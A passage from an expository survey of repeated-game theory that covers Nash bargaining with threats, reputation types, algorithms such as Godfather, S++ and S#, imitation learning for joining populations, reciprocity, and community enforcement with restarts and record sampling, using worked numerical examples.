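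2. The players agree on the achievable payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximise (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Both players know how the second stage works, so each picks the threat that will lead to the best final share.

In the simultaneous battle of the sexes with payoffs of 2 and 1, each player threatens to go to their own favourite place. Both disagreement payoffs are 0, so each player gets 1.5. To make the game asymmetric, suppose player 1 gets ½ from an evening alone at his favourite place, while player 2 still gets nothing from being alone. The efficient payoffs add up to 3, so the second stage gives player 1

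u₁ = (3 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Player 1 wants to maximize d₁ − d₂, and player 2 wants to minimize it. Each player's best threat is still to go to their own favourite place. The disagreement payoffs are then ½ and 0, so player 1 gets 1.75 and player 2 gets 1.25. They can achieve this by going together to player 1's favourite place three times out of four. A threat can be worth making even if it hurts the player who makes it, as long as it hurts the other player more.

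Abreu and Pearce assume that one possible type on each side always makes the demand and threat that follow from Nash's theory. They prove that when behavioural types of all kinds are rare enough, and about equally rare on both sides, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium gives the players nearly the payoffs in Nash's theory. The other types may change their demands over time, set deadlines or react to what the other player does, but none of these strategies can secure a significantly larger share.

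Suppose player 2 tries to get more in the asymmetric example. She demands 1.8, leaving player 1 with 1.2, while he demands 1.75 and offers her 1.25.

- Waiting costs player 2 1.25 a round, the difference between his offer and her disagreement payoff of 0. Winning would gain her 0.55.
- Waiting costs player 1 only 0.7 a round, since he gets ½ in the meantime. Winning would gain him the same 0.55.

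Player 2 is under more pressure to settle, so she keeps waiting only if player 1 is more likely to give in soon. When he doesn't give in, that is stronger evidence that he never will, so his reputation for never giving in grows about 1.8 times as fast as hers. For the two reputations to reach certainty together, she must often give in at the start. She does so with probability 0.87 if each player initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will never give in, and 0.998 if that chance is one in a million, so being greedy gains her almost nothing.

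The same theory applies to the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player threatens to defect, and they sign a contract to cooperate for 3 each. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 8 instead of 5, they agree to take turns exploiting each other, for an average of 4 each. Unlike grim trigger, the recommended type adapts to the payoffs.

### What the result depends on

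Abreu and Pearce come close to a single rule that works in every two-player game. Their recommended type is one function from payoffs to behaviour. If each player might be this type, that possibility determines the payoffs in every equilibrium. The result covers every two-player game in which bargaining leaves both players better off than disagreement, and it doesn't require the players to be especially patient.

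But much of this depends on contracts. Without them, a player who gives in has no assurance of getting what the other offered. Once both players have shown that they are rational, they are in an ordinary repeated game with all the equilibria that the folk theorem allows. Expectations about which equilibrium will follow can outweigh any reputation. A contract removes this uncertainty because a player who accepts an offer knows what will happen next. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives another argument for the same division, but it too is for repeated games with contracts.

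Without behavioural types, almost any efficient division that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs can be an equilibrium, even when the players can sign contracts.

The assumption that behavioural types announce themselves truthfully also matters. Wolitzky (2011) drops it and allows types that players can't immediately tell apart. He shows that, for any set of behavioural types, adding the right others while keeping the total probability of a behavioural type the same can make almost every efficient and individually rational division an equilibrium again. Even if the recommended type is still possible, a player who imitates it can no longer count on the recommended share.

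## Strategies that work out the cooperative outcome from the payoffs

Abreu and Pearce's recommended type adapts to any two-player game, but it relies on a contract to hold both players to their agreement. Without contracts, a player can still calculate a fair outcome from the payoffs and use repetition to enforce it. They play their side of that outcome as long as the other player does, and punish any departure. Unlike tit-for-tat, this strategy doesn't need anyone to label the moves "cooperate" and "defect".

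### From a table of payoffs to a strategy

Littman and Stone (2001) proposed an early rule of this kind, called Godfather, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*. Godfather chooses a pair of moves that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs, and plays its own move from the pair. Whenever the other player doesn't play theirs, Godfather holds them to their minmax payoff in the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule is tit-for-tat.

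Littman and Stone tested Godfather against simple learning programs, which try out moves and gradually favor those that have scored best. Each pair played 30,000 rounds, and only the last 5,000 counted. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Godfather averaged 2.95 against a learner that took its own previous move into account, but only 1.38 against one that ignored its previous move and so couldn't connect a punishment with the defection that caused it.

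They also tested Bully, which always plays the move that earns it the most when the other player makes the best reply. In their game of chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. If neither swerves, they crash and get 1 each. Bully always goes straight. Against the learner that remembers its last move, Bully averaged 3.37, compared with Godfather's 2.95. But according to slides from AT&T Labs-Research, Bully does badly against itself, because two Bullies crash in every round.

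Godfather aims at a single pair of moves, so it can't take turns. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives an algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium of any two-player repeated game in which the players care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the game. Finding an equilibrium of a one-round game is thought to be much harder, because the players can't use threats.

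Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extended the method to games in which each round consists of many moves. With their choice of target, it has four steps:

1. Find each player's minmax payoff, and the move or mixture of moves with which the other player can hold them to it.
2. Calculate how far each achievable pair of payoffs lies above the two minmax payoffs. The target is the efficient pair for which the smaller of the two gains is as large as possible.
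3. Find a cycle of moves that averages to the target. It never needs more than two of the game's outcomes.
4. Follow the cycle. If the other player departs from it, hold them to their minmax payoff long enough to make the departure unprofitable, and then resume.

If no outcome gives both players more than their minmax payoffs, as in matching pennies, each player just plays safe.

### The algorithm at work

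The earlier game between a shop and a regular customer is a good example because the two players' payoffs differ. The shop's payoff is listed first.

| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| Shop provides high quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Shop provides low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players have a minmax payoff of 1. The customer can hold the shop to that payoff by buying basic, and the shop can hold the customer to it by providing low quality.

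When the shop provides high quality and the customer buys premium, the shop gets 1 more than its minmax payoff and the customer gets 2 more. To make these gains equal, the shop can provide low quality in a share x of rounds while the customer still buys premium. The average payoffs are then 2 + x for the shop and 3 − 3x for the customer, so the gains are 1 + x and 2 − 3x. These are equal when x = ¼, which gives the target payoff of 2.25 each.

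*Cycle.* The shop provides high quality for three rounds and low quality in the fourth. The customer buys premium in all four.

*Punishment.* Let v be a player's target payoff, m their minmax payoff and b the most they can get in a round by departing from the cycle. Suppose the punishment lasts L rounds and the players then replay the interrupted round. A departure adds L + 1 rounds to the game, in which the player who departed gets at most b + Lm. The average for these extra rounds is below v if

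L > (b − v)/(v − m).

For the shop, this is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, so one round of punishment is enough. If the shop cuts quality at the wrong time, it gets 3 and then 1, an average of 2 instead of 2.25. The customer cannot get more than 2 by deviating, so one round is enough for her too.

After a punishment, the players need to replay the interrupted round because the customer gets nothing in the fourth round of the cycle. If they went back to round 1 instead, she could buy basic in the third round, accept one round of punishment and skip the fourth. She would get 3, 3, 2 and 1, which also averages 2.25, so the punishment would no longer deter her.

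Assuming that players care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds makes cooperation easier to sustain, because later payoffs count as much as immediate ones. If the players discount the future, a one-round punishment deters the shop only when its discount factor is at least about 0.74. The long-run average also makes threats credible, because a punishment of fixed length doesn't change the average, so the punisher loses nothing by carrying it out. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) therefore describes the resulting strategies as subgame perfect, although Littman and Stone claim only a Nash equilibrium in their own summary.

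In the games that Munoz de Cote and Littman study, two players move around a grid, earning 100 points for reaching a goal and usually losing 1 for each step. There are far too many possible strategies to list, so the algorithm searches for the target in rounds, each of which rules out at least half of the region where a better target could still lie. The table compares the algorithm's results with those of a method that coordinates the players' moves separately at each position.

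| Grid game | Position-by-position method | Search for a fair target |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 88.3 and 43.7 | 83.6 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5 each | 88.8 each |
| One player starts in a worse position | 32.1 and 42.1 | 37.2 each |

In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can race to a shared goal in the centre or walk to a private goal further away. Munoz de Cote and Littman expected that in the cooperative solution both players would walk to their private goals. The algorithm found a slightly better solution, in which one player stops beside the shared goal, waits for the other to reach a private goal, and then steps in. The players swap roles from round to round.

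The method doesn't extend easily to three or more players. With two players, finding the harshest punishment means solving a zero-sum game, which computers can do quickly. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, show that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is as hard as finding one in a two-player one-round game.

Like a rule that works across a class of games, Littman and Stone's algorithm can be written before the game is known. But it guarantees much less, only that neither player gains by switching if both use the strategies it produces. The repeated game still has many other equilibria, including one where the shop chooses low quality and the customer chooses basic in every round.

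In this game, one of Fudenberg and Maskin's types can rule out those other equilibria. If each player has a 1% chance of being a type that follows the four-round cycle and punishes any departure until the end, rational players also follow the cycle until about 240 rounds remain. But their argument relies on the stage game having only one Nash equilibrium, which is also the punishment. Many other games have several equilibria, or harsher punishments that are not equilibria.

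### Two ideas of fairness

Munoz de Cote and Littman acknowledge that other targets are also defensible, such as the one that maximises the product of the two players' gains. In the shop's game, that product is (1 + x)(2 − 3x), which is largest at x = 0. A player who uses this target expects high quality in every round, which gives payoffs of 2 and 3.

Now suppose the shop aims for equal gains and the customer for the largest product. Each punishes a departure for one round.

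| Round | Shop | Customer | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | High quality | Premium | 2, 3 |
| 4 | Low quality, as its cycle requires | Premium | 3, 0 |
| 5 | High quality, to restart its cycle | Basic, to punish round 4 | 0, 2 |
| 6 | Low quality, to punish round 5 | Premium, to restore cooperation | 3, 0 |
| 7 | High quality, to resume its cycle | Basic, to punish round 6 | 0, 2 |

Rounds 6 and 7 repeat forever. The shop averages 1.5 and the customer 1, although under either standard the shop would get at least 2 and the customer at least 2.25. If they punished permanently, both would soon get only 1.

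The customer could end the conflict by accepting the shop's cycle, which would give her 2.25. But a program that always gives way would also accept a cycle with low quality in two rounds out of five, which would give her 1.8. The players are therefore bargaining again, and each gains by seeming unwilling to compromise.

Even two copies of the same program can end up in this conflict, because whether gains are equal depends on the units, as total payoffs do. If we double the shop's payoffs, high quality and premium gives it 4, which is 2 more than its new minmax payoff of 2. The customer's gain is also 2, so the target is now high quality in every round. A shop that counts its profits in the original units would therefore disagree with a customer who counts the shop's profits in the doubled units, although they run the same program and their preferences haven't changed.

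The product avoids this problem, as it does in the battle of the sexes, so two players who use it will agree on the target payoffs if they know the game. They still need a shared convention for the order of moves in the cycle.

### Players who must first learn the game

So far both players have known both sets of payoffs. In 2004, Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed efficient learning equilibrium, a standard for players who have to discover the payoffs. It treats the learning programs as the players' strategies. If both players use the prescribed programs, they must soon earn at least what they would in a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. If one player switches to another program, the switch must soon stop being profitable. "Soon" means within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required.

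When the players can see each other's moves and payoffs, they can meet this standard in every two-player repeated game. They first try every combination of moves, which takes four rounds in a 2×2 game. Then they calculate what to do and punish anyone who refuses to play their part. If they can see each other's moves but not payoffs, an equilibrium that meets the standard may not exist, because a player can't calculate how to punish someone whose payoffs are unknown. Common-interest games are an exception, because an outcome that is good for one player is also good for the other.

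In an efficient learning equilibrium, players do not need to know the game in advance, but both still have to use programs designed to work together. A player who uses a different program has no guarantee of cooperation.

### Joining a population that already cooperates

Loftin and colleagues study a population whose members cooperate well with one another, though each has private payoffs. An outsider doesn't know the members' conventions but can study recordings of them playing together, which include the players' payoffs. The researchers ask how many recordings the outsider needs before it can cooperate with a member nearly as well as another member would.

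The answer depends on two assumptions about the members. The first is that they are *consistent*. A player's regret at the end of a game is how much more it would have earned by making the best single move in every round, if the other player's moves had stayed the same. A consistent player's average regret is very likely to be small against any opponent, so the player can't keep ignoring an obviously better move.

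The second assumption is that the members are *compatible*. When two of them meet, each is very likely to get an average payoff almost as high as in some efficient equilibrium of the one-round game. An equilibrium is efficient if no other equilibrium is better for both players.

Neither assumption is enough alone. Consistent players may settle into a poor pattern that gives them no reason for regret, such as always playing B in a coordination game where both would do better playing A. Recordings of such players would not show the outsider anything better. Compatible players who aren't consistent may use grim trigger. A single wrong move by the outsider could then end cooperation for good, so the outsider would have to imitate a member perfectly throughout the game.

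If the members are consistent and compatible, the outsider only has to imitate one of them for the first few rounds. During that time, the partner reveals their payoffs and the two settle into a good pattern of play. The outsider then commits to a way of playing against which the partner's best reply earns the partner, on average, at least as much as that pattern. A consistent partner will come close to making the best reply. Loftin and colleagues call this strategy imitate-then-commit.

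In a battle of the sexes, the pair might spend the first rounds alternating between the two places. The outsider can then toss a coin to pick one place and go there in every remaining round. The partner does best to go there too, with an equal chance of getting 2 or 1 per round. The average of 1.5 is the same as from taking turns, but the outsider no longer has to follow the population's conventions.

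### How much data the outsider needs

Loftin and colleagues measure success by the partner's payoff. They compare it with what the partner would get in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for them, and limit the expected shortfall. In their result, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the game lasts N rounds and the outsider imitates for m of them. Let e be the small shortfall or regret that the definitions of compatible and consistent allow, and p the probability that a member fails to meet them. The partner's expected shortfall per round is then at most

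2p + d + (3 − 2m/N)e.

The term d is the cost of imperfect imitation. With a possible moves per player, t possible sets of payoffs and D recorded games, it is

d = a^(2(m+1)) × t × m² × ln(D)/D,

or m if that is smaller. The amount of data grows exponentially with the number of rounds to imitate, because a member's next move may depend on everything that has happened so far. With imitate-then-commit, that number is m instead of N.

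Suppose each player has two moves and two possible sets of payoffs, and the game lasts 100 rounds. The table shows how many recordings make d equal to 0.05.

| Rounds to imitate | Recorded games needed by the formula |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 1.3 million |
| 5 | about 74 million |
| 40 | about 2 × 10³¹ |
| 100 | about 4 × 10⁶⁸ |

This greatly reduces the data needed, but even five rounds require a lot. The guarantee is also loose. If m is 5, e is 0.05 and p is 0.01, the partner's expected shortfall could be as high as 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.145 = 0.215 per round.

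The outsider also cannot always stop imitating after a few rounds, because the theorem requires the members' average payoffs to be close to efficient by the time imitation ends. Suppose members begin with a handshake, a sequence of moves from which each player learns what the other wants, and it lowers each member's total payoff by 2 points. The average shortfall falls to 0.05 only after 40 rounds, and for imitation that long the formula requires more recordings than anyone could collect.

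Loftin and colleagues also prove that some data is unavoidable, because a population's handshake may be arbitrary. If it lasts k rounds, it can unfold in a^(2k) ways. An outsider who has seen M of them, and guesses at random in the others, fails with probability

(1 − 1/a^k)(1 − M/a^(2k)).

With two moves and a five-round handshake, the outsider must have seen at least 972 of the 1,024 possible handshakes to keep the chance of failure below 5%. If all are equally common, this takes about 3,000 recordings on average. The required number of distinct handshakes therefore grows in proportion to a^(2k), as the theorem states. The proof ends with a^(3k), which can't be right because only a^(2k) handshakes exist. Better methods or better proofs might narrow the gap between a few thousand recordings and 74 million.

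Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, apply the same result to AI assistants trained on human conversations. In their example, an office assistant keeps assigning work unfairly, and the staff stop telling it about their personal constraints. Conversations between human colleagues may contain nothing like this, leaving an assistant that only imitates them with no good response to learn. They suggest pure imitation may be the wrong training goal for an assistant that works with people over a long time.

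The standard of success is lower than it may sound because it comes from the one-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with a steady cooperator has a regret of 2 per round, since defecting would have earned 5 instead of 3. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players are not consistent, while two players who always defect are both consistent and compatible. In the shop's game, the only equilibrium of a single round gives each player 1, so an outsider could meet the standard without ever getting the 2.25 per player that Littman and Stone's method can sustain. The results are useful mainly in games such as the battle of the sexes, where a single round has good equilibria and the difficulty is choosing one.

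### Choosing among several strategies

A program can also calculate several strategies from the payoffs and find out which one suits its partner. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) compared 25 programs for playing repeated games. The programs played 144 kinds of 2×2 game, which differ in how the two players rank the four outcomes, over 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The six measures used to rank the programs included average payoff against all the others, worst result against any of them, and success in evolutionary competition.

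The best program was S++, which Crandall had introduced in 2014. It begins by calculating a set of strategies from the payoffs. Some of them offer a fair deal and enforce it, others try to bully the partner, and one learns a best reply. S++ also keeps an aspiration level, the payoff per round that it currently aims for. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the highest payoff that each strategy could bring.
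2. Discard the strategies for which this is below the aspiration level.
3. Choose one of the others, with a tendency to keep a strategy that has met the aspiration level, and follow it for several rounds.
4. Move the aspiration level towards the average payoff from those rounds, and start again.

After m rounds with an average payoff of r, an aspiration level of α becomes λ^m × α + (1 − λ^m) × r, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.99, an aspiration level of 3 falls to 2.81 after ten rounds with an average payoff of 1. A player who fails to get the best deal therefore gradually becomes willing to try more modest ones.

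The table gives some of the programs' ranks. The first three columns are for average payoff against all the programs, and the last is the mean over all six measures and all three lengths.

| Program | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Godfather, in a generous version | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Exp3, which minimises regret | 19 | 23 | 11 | 17.2 |
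| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 | 17 | 24 | 17.6 |
| Random moves | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24.4 |

Godfather and win-stay, lose-shift fall behind in longer games because they don't adapt to their partners. Minimising regret, which makes a player consistent, doesn't lead to high payoffs either.

Bully ranks high because many of the programs give in to a player who insists on the better outcome, so these tests partly measure how well a strategy exploits such programs. S++ also exploits them. When two copies of S++ play chicken, each first tries to bully the other, and they settle on a fair arrangement only after that fails. Against Bully, S++ learns to give in, so a rational player who knew they were facing S++ would do better in chicken by bullying it than by cooperating. Because a rule that works across a class must do so even at priors close to 1, S++ doesn't work across all these games.

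### Adding conversation

Crandall and colleagues found that S++ cooperated with people about as often as people cooperated with each other, but both rates were low. They therefore enabled it to exchange messages and called the new version S#. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly change the payoffs or bind anyone. S# announces plans, makes threats and comments on what has happened. When the partner proposes a plan, S# considers only the strategies that fit the plan, provided that at least one of them meets S#'s aspiration level.

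In three studies, 220 people played a total of 472 games. The last study involved 66 people and three games: chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which the players do best by taking turns. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or S#. In some games, they could start each round by sending messages from the same list of 19 that S# used.

Without messages, people seldom established cooperation, whether they were paired with each other or with S#. With messages, mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair. Participants judged S# to be about as good as people at using messages to promote cooperation, and many couldn't tell whether they were playing with S# or a person. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise.

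Pairs of S# cooperated much more than pairs of people did. Once cooperation was established, S# usually kept cooperating, and it usually did what it had announced. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable number broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#.

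Messages also helped in a more complicated game, in which two players take turns picking from a set of nine blocks. They can divide the blocks equally for 18 points each, or let one player have a set worth 40 while the other gets 10. If they alternate who gets the better set, each averages 25. Sending messages substantially raised the payoffs of an early version of S# when it played with people, even though it could not respond to their messages.

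The evidence on people comes from only five games, and participants in the last study could send only messages from the list. Without messages, S# is identical to S++ and doesn't reliably cooperate with people. The results also depend on who is playing. Crandall and colleagues show that S# is a good partner for many people and programs, but they don't prove that rational players would cooperate with it.

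Infra-Bayesian haggling is a more theoretical proposal in which players also lower their demands. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the world and the agent prepares for the worst case the hypothesis allows. Roughly, a haggling agent starts with an optimistic hypothesis about how much the other player will let it have, and switches to a less optimistic one when play proves it wrong. Two such players typically reach an efficient outcome. The proposal is a self-described informal sketch, with no proof that covers every game or limit on how long the haggling might last.

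### Caring about players who care in return

The Bayesian Reciprocator in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* has no target to enforce. In each game, it chooses the move that maximises

its own payoff + B × the other player's payoff,

where B is its current belief that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If it is certain of this, it counts the other's payoff as much as its own. If it is certain of the opposite, it acts selfishly.

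Suppose a player can give up 1 so that the other gains 3. The Reciprocator helps if 3B is more than 1, that is, if B is above one third. With strangers, B starts at 0.5, and the Reciprocator divides the rest equally between the other types it considers possible. If these are a selfish type and an altruist who always counts the other's payoff in full, each starts at 0.25.

The Reciprocator allows for mistakes. In one example, it assumes that players make the wrong move 2.5% of the time and starts with a 0.5 probability that a stranger is also a Reciprocator. If the stranger helps, that probability rises only to 0.66, because an altruist would have helped too. If the stranger refuses, it falls to about 0.05 and the Reciprocator stops helping.

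If Bob refuses to help Alice and she then refuses to help him, she may be selfish, or she may be a Reciprocator who now thinks Bob is selfish. To tell which, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him, what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having each pair of players track what an outsider would conclude from everything that both have seen.

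In the generated games, one player chooses among options with different costs to themselves and benefits to others, and no option is labeled as cooperative. Each population had ten players, and players who did well became more common. With average costs of 1 and benefits of 5, reciprocators were the most common type if each pair met at least three times. When pairs met nine times, reciprocators remained the most common as long as players made mistakes less than 30% of the time.

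In the prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed with tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, extortionate rules and others. It became the most common rule for most combinations of game length, error rate and benefit, whether players moved at the same time or took turns. Without the Reciprocator, the most successful cooperative rule was win-stay-lose-shift when players moved at the same time and Forgiver when they took turns.

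The Reciprocator loses to selfish players in games of one or two rounds when nobody else is watching. In a version where players meet only once but observe everybody else's encounters, selfish players also win if observers misread at least 7.5% of moves. Misreadings lead players to form different beliefs, but each player assumes that the others saw what it saw.

The Reciprocator's starting belief can also prevent cooperation that would benefit both players. If it costs 1 to give the other player 1.5, two players who always help each other gain 0.5 each per exchange. But a Reciprocator with a belief of 0.5 values the benefit at only 0.75, which is less than the cost, so it refuses. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that their tournament results don't depend much on the starting belief, although a higher one would make the Reciprocator easier for selfish strangers to exploit.

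In the tournaments, the Reciprocator's list of possible types included every rival it would meet. A rational player who isn't on the list can exploit the Reciprocator's tolerance of mistakes. Suppose the players take turns choosing whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3, and the rational player helps on only every other turn of its own. The Reciprocator's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.66 when the rational player helps and returns to 0.5 when it refuses. Because the belief never falls below one third, the Reciprocator always helps. The rational player averages 2.5 per exchange instead of the 2 from steady cooperation, and the Reciprocator gets only 0.5.

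## Large populations and changing partners

Most of the results so far rely on two players staying together, so that one can respond to the other's defection in the next round. In a large population, players may meet someone new every round or choose to leave a partner, so defectors may be gone before their partner can punish them. A larger population is also more likely to include a player who follows a fixed rule. If one player in a hundred does, most pairs won't include such a player, but a population of a thousand almost certainly will.

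In the early 1990s, Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that patient players can cooperate with strangers they know nothing about. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against them, and from then on defects against everybody. A defection therefore spreads through the population and eventually reaches the defector's own future partners. But a single player who always defects would ruin this arrangement, as Ellison himself pointed out and Heller and Mohlin recall in *Observations on Cooperation* (2018). In a population of 1,000 that changes partners every round, defection would spread to nearly everybody in about 13 rounds.

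Fudenberg and Wolitzky's *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* studies a version of community enforcement that tolerates some defections. As errors become more common or defecting becomes more tempting, players under this version lose more than players in fixed partnerships do, so it suits relationships with little at stake.

### Making it costly to leave

Suppose players can stay with a partner for as long as they like, or leave and start again with a stranger who knows nothing about them. Grim trigger then no longer deters defection, because a player can defect for a payoff of 5, leave, and do the same to the next partner.

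In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) make leaving a partner unprofitable without giving players any information about each other. Everybody follows the same planned sequence of moves with each partner. If either player departs from it, both start the sequence again with somebody new. The first few rounds, which Berker and Conitzer call the hazing period, have low payoffs, and a player who leaves has to go through them again.

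The sequence ends in a move that both players repeat forever, which gives each a payoff of 3 in the running example. If the players are very patient, the sequence is stable when, in every round, the points a player has already given up relative to that final payoff exceed what the player could gain over it by deviating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each opening round of mutual defection gives up 2 points and defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so one opening round is not quite enough.

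| Planned sequence | Payoffs of a player who keeps defecting and leaving | Average | Average from following the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate from the start | 5, 5, 5, … | 5 | 3 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 1, 5, 1, 5, … | 3 | 3 |
| Defect twice, then cooperate | 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5, … | 2.33 | 3 |

In the second row, a player who discounts the future at all prefers to defect, because the payoff of 5 comes early. The stable plan that loses the least payoff is to defect twice and then cooperate forever. It requires δ + δ² > 1, or a discount factor above about 0.62. Two rounds of punishment in a fixed pair require the same minimum discount factor, because starting again also means two rounds of mutual defection.

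In any prisoner's dilemma, the number of opening defections must be greater than (T − R)/(R − P). If P is 2.9 instead of 1, the minimum is 21. No fixed number of opening defections therefore works for all payoffs, just as no fixed punishment length does.

In other games, players may give up less by opening with steps that build up trust. In one of Berker and Conitzer's examples, two players get 4 each from mutual defection, 5 each from a modest form of cooperation and 8 each from full cooperation. A player who defects against a full cooperator gets 14, a gain of 6. Two opening rounds of defection would give up 8 points, but one round of defection followed by one of modest cooperation gives up only 7, which still exceeds the gain from defecting. Finding the opening that gives up the least is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for every game, though Berker and Conitzer's algorithms are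 quick in practice. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) extends the approach to games in which the two players' positions differ.

Players who always defect can also lower the payoff from leaving a partner. Heller and Mohlin mention 1996 work by Ghosh and Ray in which a sizeable share of such players helps the others to cooperate. Suppose that in the running example a share x of the players looking for a partner always defect, and the rest cooperate from the first round. A player who defected on every new partner would average 5(1 − x) + x, or 5 − 4x, which is less than 3 if x is more than one half. Cooperating pairs stay together, so defectors can be common among those looking for a partner even if they are rare in the population.

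### Whether populations learn to start slowly

A stable sequence matters little if players never reach it. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study a very large population in which each player plays a sequence of m moves and then repeats the last move forever. Sequences that earn more than average become more common.

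With the payoffs of the running example and very patient players, sequences of two moves always lead to defection. With three moves, the population can also settle on defecting twice and then cooperating. It ends in permanent defection only if players who always defect are initially more than twice as common as players with that sequence. If the initial mix is random, the chance of permanent defection is one third. For longer sequences of m moves, the chance is at most 1/(2m − 3), which is 1 in 11 for seven moves and 1 in 37 for twenty.

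These figures apply to a population that starts with a random mix of all possible sequences. A population in which nearly everyone already defects will keep defecting.

Populations that learn to cooperate tend to wait longer than necessary before they start. With seven moves there are 16 stable cooperative sequences, and in Russell and colleagues' simulations, more of the initial population mixes settled on those with longer hazing periods. The sequence that loses the least payoff to hazing does badly because so many other sequences exploit it by defecting later.

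The one advantage of longer openings is that they make cooperation more robust to accidental breakups. If relationships break up by accident with a fixed probability after each round, a cooperative sequence can be stable only if that probability is below (R − P)/(T − P), which is one half in the running example. The opening has to be very long when the probability is close to this limit.

### Seeing a few of a partner's past moves

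In Heller and Mohlin's model, players in a very large population meet a new partner every round. Before playing, they see a random sample of that partner's past moves. Players are very patient, and their strategies depend only on how many defections they see. A small share of players are committed to fixed rules, at least one of which involves choosing at random, so every possible record occurs. Heller and Mohlin look for equilibria that remain as the committed share shrinks towards zero.

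Permanent defection is such an equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation may be another, depending on whether a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator (T − R) or against a defector (P − S).

In the running example, defecting gains a player 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. Suppose a partner with a clean record will cooperate with probability 0.95, and a partner with several defections with probability 0.6. Defecting then gains 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95 points on average against the first and 1.6 against the second. It also damages the player's own record, which reduces their payoff in later rounds by the same amount whoever the current partner is. A player who rewards clean records cooperates with the first partner and defects against the second. For both choices to be optimal, the later reduction would have to be at least 1.95 points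 and at most 1.6, which is impossible.

If players treat a partner with a clean record differently from one without, they defect against the one with the clean record. Partners then cooperate with a player who always defects at least as often as with anyone else, and that player also gains by defecting in every round. Permanent defection is therefore the only equilibrium, no matter how many past moves players see.

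This argument needs the committed players, because they make a bad record a sign that its owner will defect again. Without them, there are equilibria in which everyone is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and so is willing to reward good records. The argument also assumes that strategies ignore the date and the player's own history. Without that assumption, Heller and Mohlin can rule out only full cooperation.

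With the sucker's payoff lowered from 0 to −5, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 6 against a defector. If players see two past moves, and the committed players cooperate or defect at random with equal probability, cooperation is an equilibrium when one in six of the ordinary players defects after seeing exactly one defection.

| Defections seen | Chance that the partner defects | Gain from defecting now | Later cost | Best move |
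|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 2 | 2.67 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 1/6 | 2.67 | 2.67 | Either |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 2.67 | Defect |

On average, two future partners see any given move. After seeing a single defection, each defects with probability 1/6, and each such defection lowers the player's payoff by 8 points, from 3 to −5. The expected later loss is therefore 2 × 1/6 × 8 = 2.67 points.

The chance in the middle row is only 1/6 because two thirds of the players who show exactly one defection are ordinary players, who will now cooperate, and the other third are committed players, who defect half the time.

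Heller and Mohlin prove that this is essentially the only way to sustain full cooperation. If nobody punished a single defection, players could defect occasionally, and two defections would almost never appear in the same sample. If everybody punished it, each defection would lead to about two more, and defection would spread. If players saw only one past move, many partners would not punish a constant defector. Cooperation then also requires T − R to be less than R − P.

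In *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) find a similar dividing line without committed players. In their model, players have limited lifespans, and each player's record counts their defections, with occasional errors. If T − R is at least P − S, the only equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers their own move is permanent defection. When P − S is sufficiently larger than T − R, a tolerant form of grim trigger can sustain cooperation. Players lose their good standing only after a certain number of defections, and those close to the limit cooperate even with known defectors to avoid reaching it. Being exploited punishes them without spreading defection, because it adds defections only to the records of players who have already lost their good standing.

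### What players need to see

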